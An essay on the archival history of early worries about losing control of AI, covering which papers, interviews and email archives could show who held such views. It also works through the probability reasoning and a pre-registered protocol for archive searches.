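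Nobody seems to have published a location for Minsky's papers. Kent State University's *Marvin Lee Minsky* (1998), part of a guide to pioneers of information science, leaves the location blank. Minsky lived until 2016, so an archive may have acquired the papers after the guide was published, and a historian should ask MIT. Two other sources could partly substitute for them. University at Albany Libraries' *Artificial Intelligence Memoranda of the AI Laboratory* describes 455 sheets of microfiche containing formal and informal memos from MIT's AI laboratory between 1958 and 1979. SNAC's *Minsky, Marvin Lee, 1927-* lists a November 1989 interview at the University of Minnesota.

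Critics and indifferent researchers also left papers. CHSTM's *Joseph Weizenbaum Personal Archives* describes the files of an MIT computer scientist who became one of AI's best-known critics. The files are mostly correspondence and run from the 1950s to the 1990s. The papers of Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, are even easier to study because Carnegie Mellon University has digitised them, according to CHSTM's *Carnegie Mellon University*.

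The records of scientific societies matter because a society can put a subject on its members' agenda. For AI, the closest available substitute is probably the Nilsson papers at Stanford. Stanford University Libraries' *Guide to the Nils John Nilsson papers SC0944* lists 21 linear feet from 1977 to 2009, including conference and meeting materials. Minsky was president of the AAAI in 1981–82, followed by Nilsson and then McCarthy. Researchers could use their terms to check what earlier presidents did, which the discussion of Horvitz's panel did not do.

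Funders' files are also promising because they record applicants' aims and the doubts that referees shared in confidence. The Rockefeller Foundation, whose archive is in Sleepy Hollow, New York, paid for Wiener's work with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and for the Dartmouth workshop. The Science Research Council's papers on the Lighthill review should be in Britain's National Archives. But officials usually organise such files by grant, so a worry that never led to an application may have no file.

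Digital files create their own bias, because a historian can search 4.6 gigabytes for "takeover" in minutes but has to read paper page by page. Private concern will therefore seem to grow once AI researchers begin to write on computers, even if it doesn't.

### What has already turned up

A few archive finds have already changed the record. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked Wiener for an article on what the "ultimate machine age" would be like. According to *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013), the newspaper's Sunday editor disliked the first draft, Wiener rewrote it, and the article never appeared. Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it in MIT's archives in December 2012 while researching the philosopher Karl Popper. In the article, *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), Wiener warned that any independence people give a learning machine could also let it defy their wishes.

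The essay's warning predates Turing's broadcast by two years. A newspaper commissioned the essay, but no search of newspapers could find it, because Wiener gave up on it. He was away from MIT and decided that retrieving his earlier draft would be too much trouble. None of the accounts in this history would have predicted that, so none should get credit for explaining it.

Anyone who searched only journals and books would date Good's idea of an "explosion" of machine intelligence to the 1960s, but it is on page 17 of a research report that IBM issued in 1959. Samuel, who refuted Wiener in 1960, worked at IBM at the time. If IBM kept a distribution list for the report, it could show whether he had received Good's argument.

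Minsky is the most instructive find because he was as central to the field as anyone. McCorduck's book quotes him as wanting a certain number of people to worry about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day". Muehlhauser later collected Minsky's remarks on AI risk from the 1980s and 1990s. One is from his 1984 afterword to *True Names*, a short science-fiction novel by Vernor Vinge. In it, Minsky worried that machines might not do what people want because people struggle to say what they want.

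Minsky therefore agreed with at least part of the warning, but he said so where few colleagues would look for research. In 1985 he gave an after-dinner speech to a computer industry forum. A blogger who signs as ^z kept a transcript for almost twenty years and reports in *MarvinMinskySpeaks* that much of it overlaps with the afterword. Someone should check whether the overlap includes the passages about danger. If it does, computer executives heard the warning in 1985 and apparently did not act on it.

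Minsky was AAAI president between the publication of McCorduck's book and the afterword. If he never raised his worries with the association's council, it would be useful to know why. If he did and the council refused to take them up, the minutes or someone's letters may record the reasons.

### The timeline as a sample

Muehlhauser's timeline is the usual starting point for finding early warnings, and it is good for that. But it is a poor sample of what people thought, because none of its 13 entries, which run from 1863 to 1993, is by a sceptic, and four rest wholly or partly on plays and novels.

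A commenter on *AI Risk & Opportunity* complained in 2012 that Muehlhauser was "creating a cherry picked set" by leaving out the many qualified people who doubted the idea. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised the idea before 1993. The commenter answered that nobody explicitly criticises an idea until it becomes popular, and before then people just express other opinions.

Both had a point. A timeline can't include criticism that nobody wrote down, and a lack of published criticism doesn't show that people agreed. But some critics did write, and the timeline omits Samuel's reply to Wiener, which was published 33 years before the timeline ends, though it was not aimed at the intelligence explosion.

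The timeline also leaves out people who shared the fear, such as Fredkin, who was in print in 1979 and was blunter than most of the people listed. In the comments, readers suggested earlier versions of ideas already on it. Each date is therefore the latest that an idea could have first appeared, and more searching can only make it earlier. Muehlhauser compiled the timeline for modest reasons, such as discouraging hero worship and finding any good ideas that later authors had missed (he found none), and not to test theories of agenda-setting.

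A fair sample has to start from a list of people that somebody drew up for another purpose, such as McCorduck's interviewees. SNAC's *McCorduck, Pamela, 1940-* (2016) names the 36 scientists she interviewed in 1974 and 1975, and Carnegie Mellon holds the collection. They include Good, Fredkin, Minsky, McCarthy, Michie, Samuel, Weizenbaum and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought AI was failing. Only Good has his own entry in Muehlhauser's timeline.

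McCorduck chose these people for their importance to AI, not for their views on its dangers, and she interviewed them decades before those views became respectable. A historian could record, for each of the 36 interviews, whether the person raises loss of control, accepts it, rejects it or never mentions it, and whether McCorduck asked, since someone who wasn't asked may still have had a lot to say about it. If 25 of the 36 knew the argument, ignorance could no longer explain the silence of the field's leaders, though it might still explain their students' silence.

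The recordings or transcripts could also show what Fredkin meant. The book includes only selected remarks, and he may have named the colleagues who agreed with him in the full interview.

### Memories and dated letters

Interviews from before about 2000 are much more useful than later ones. *Guide to the Computer Oral History Collection* (Oswald, 1996) covers Smithsonian interviews from 1969 to 1973 and from 1977. *Guide to the Charles Babbage Institute Oral History Collection* (Hartwig, 2010) covers transcripts from 1979 to 1991. These transcripts include interviews with McCarthy, Newell and Nilsson, but Stanford selected them for their relevance to its own computer science. The interviewers probably asked few questions about danger, so a transcript that never mentions it is weak evidence of what the person thought.

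Nilsson interviewed McCarthy for the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) half a century after the Dartmouth workshop. Memories that old can be accurate, but they may also have changed over time. In a 1988 book review, McCarthy had also recalled choosing the name "artificial intelligence" partly to avoid having to follow Wiener or argue with him. If the field's founders did decide early on to ignore Wiener, that would explain well why his warning made little headway among AI researchers. A letter from 1955 or 1956 giving the same reason for the name would be stronger evidence than McCarthy's later recollection.

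Knowing how things turned out also shapes how people remember the more recent past. *Diary of a Doomer*, a retrospective essay by a researcher who spent the 2010s arguing about AI risk, recalls that most AI researchers "just did not want to hear about it". The essay suggests that because deep learning had been the underdog for years, its supporters were unwilling to hear that its success might be bad news. It also describes Yoshua Bengio moving from dismissing the concern to thinking that a few people should work on it. Emails from those years would show when Bengio's view changed, and whether other researchers gave reasons that the researcher who wrote the essay has forgotten or never believed.

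Recollections are most misleading when an opinion has since become fashionable. After 2023, a retired researcher may sincerely remember worrying about AI risk in 1970, whether or not they did. A letter postmarked 1970 can't have been influenced by later opinion, but letters can mislead too, because people flatter famous correspondents. Someone who thought Wiener's article was nonsense could still have thanked him for a "most stimulating" read. The best evidence is a letter to a third person, in which the writer had no reason to be polite to Wiener.

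### The Extropians list

The Extropians were technology enthusiasts who hoped to overcome human limits such as ageing. They launched an email list in 1991, and Muehlhauser says it hosted hundreds of discussions in which members proposed ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. This makes the list the most likely place to find an organised community that existed before the Singularity Institute.

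Muehlhauser wrote that subscribers had agreed to keep the archive's discussions from before 1998 private, and that publishing them would require permission from everyone involved. About a week later Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had put up a public copy of the archive, pointed out that it included messages from 1996 and 1997. A saved copy of *AI Risk & Opportunity* shows that Muehlhauser replied that May, "I probably got the year wrong." The private period therefore probably runs from 1991 to about 1996, although nobody in the exchange established exactly when it ended.

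Wei Dai also found that the site with the original archive blocked search engines, so none of its messages appeared in Google. Anyone who searched the web for early discussions of AI risk and found nothing could therefore have wrongly concluded that there were none.

The missing years include 1993, when Vinge published his essay on the singularity. A historian could ask former members for their own messages, which each member is free to release. Or a member who still has the full archive could count the messages on loss of control each month and publish only the totals. We would learn a lot from the totals, and publishing them wouldn't break the agreement.

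For the years that are public, the archive is a better test of Haas's theory than any network of co-authors. Every message has a date and an author, and most are replies to somebody. A researcher could see who argued with whom, whether the same people stayed with the subject for years, and whether they came to agree on causes and on what to do. Hundreds of messages about superhuman machines would not be enough to support the theory. If the members who wrote most of them mainly wanted to build the machines quickly, they would have been a community of enthusiasts, some of whom later changed their minds.

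We can't learn much from the list about the silence of AI researchers, because most of its members were not AI researchers. It is mainly useful for finding out whether the campaigners of the 2000s came from an existing group or had to build one.

### How much it means to find nothing

Suppose that a community of worried researchers existed in the 1970s and had a 30% chance of leaving a trace in each of four archives. If the chances are independent, a search of all four will find nothing with probability

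0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24

If there was no community, the search is certain to find nothing. So finding nothing is only about four times as likely without a community as with one. A historian who started at even odds should still see a 19% chance that the community existed.

The result depends heavily on how likely a trace was in the first place.

| Chance of a trace in each archive | Chance of finding nothing in all four | Chance that the community existed anyway, starting from even odds |
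|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% | 19% |
| 60% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The 30% is itself the product of several steps. Say there is a 90% chance that somebody wrote a relevant letter, a 70% chance that the recipient kept it, a 60% chance that it reached an archive, and an 80% chance that the historian reads the right folder. Then

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.30

The historian controls only the last figure. A historian in a hurry who sees a tenth of the folders cuts the product to under 4%, and would then have about an 86% chance of finding nothing in four archives even if the community had existed. A quick search that finds nothing is therefore almost no evidence that the community didn't exist.

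The calculation also assumes that each archive is a separate chance, which is doubtful. Suppose there is an even chance that the members did all their talking face to face, as Wiener often did with his colleagues, and left nothing anywhere. If they did write letters, each archive has a 60% chance of holding one. The average chance per archive is still 30%, but the probability of finding nothing becomes

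0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.51

which is more than double the earlier figure. Searching forty archives instead of four would hardly help, because it could never bring the result below 0.5.

A better test is to look for one trace that ought to be there. If researchers had taken Wiener's article seriously, at least one would very probably have written to him about it in 1960. If the chance of that is 90%, there is only a 10% chance that his file for the rest of that year would contain no such letter. Finding none would therefore be stronger evidence than finding nothing in all four of the original archives. It would take seven archives, each with a 30% chance of holding a trace, to do as well.

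A control search can show whether such a high figure is reasonable. Wiener's files contain letters about military research and about unemployment from automation, so he was willing to discuss the social effects of his work by post, and he kept the letters. An absence of letters about losing control of machines would be hard to blame on bad filing if the 1960 folders held twenty letters about jobs, but it would mean very little if they held none about any social question.

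### A protocol to write before the visit

It is easy to fool oneself in an archive, because almost anyone who searches 71 boxes of letters with a theory in mind can find a sentence that fits it. Before opening any boxes, the historian should therefore write down what to read and what each result would mean, and deposit a dated copy of this plan. The table shows one possible plan.

| Where | Dates and files | Names to look for | Finding that would count against an account |
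|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener papers, MIT | May to December 1960, from folder 281 | Samuel, McCarthy, Minsky, Simon, Newell | Capability: researchers accept the danger although they think machines are still weak |
| McCorduck interviews, Carnegie Mellon | 1974–75, all 36 | Everyone on the list | Epistemic community: most know the argument without any community to spread it, and reject it because machines are weak |
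| McCarthy papers, Stanford | 1965–90, letters first | Michie, Moravec | Interest: private letters are as dismissive of the danger as applications for money |
| Nilsson papers, Stanford | 1981–84, AAAI meetings | Minsky, Nilsson, McCarthy | Multiple streams: a willing president and a workable proposal meet at the start of a term, and nothing follows |
| Extropians archive, online | 1996–2003, every thread on superhuman machines | The twenty most frequent authors | Null: the share of AI messages that discuss loss of control rises clearly |

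The plan should also set a stopping point, such as "every folder from May to December 1960." Searching "until something turns up" guarantees a biased result. The historian should list the folders that held nothing relevant, so that later researchers know those folders have been checked.

As with citations, two people other than the historian should label the passages without seeing the dates. Here the historian should also hide the names of the writer and recipient. The labellers will still be able to guess these details from some letters, but not from most passages about machines in general.

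Stanford stores these collections off-site and needs 48 hours' notice to fetch them. MIT requires separate permission to publish from its papers, and the copyright in a letter usually belongs to the writer's heirs. A researcher who wants to quote thirty letters may have to trace thirty families, so it helps to decide early which letters the argument needs.

Reading outside the plan is still worthwhile, since Fernstedt found Wiener's lost essay while looking for something else. The historian should use such finds to choose the next archive but report them separately, because a letter that prompted a theory can't also be used to test it.
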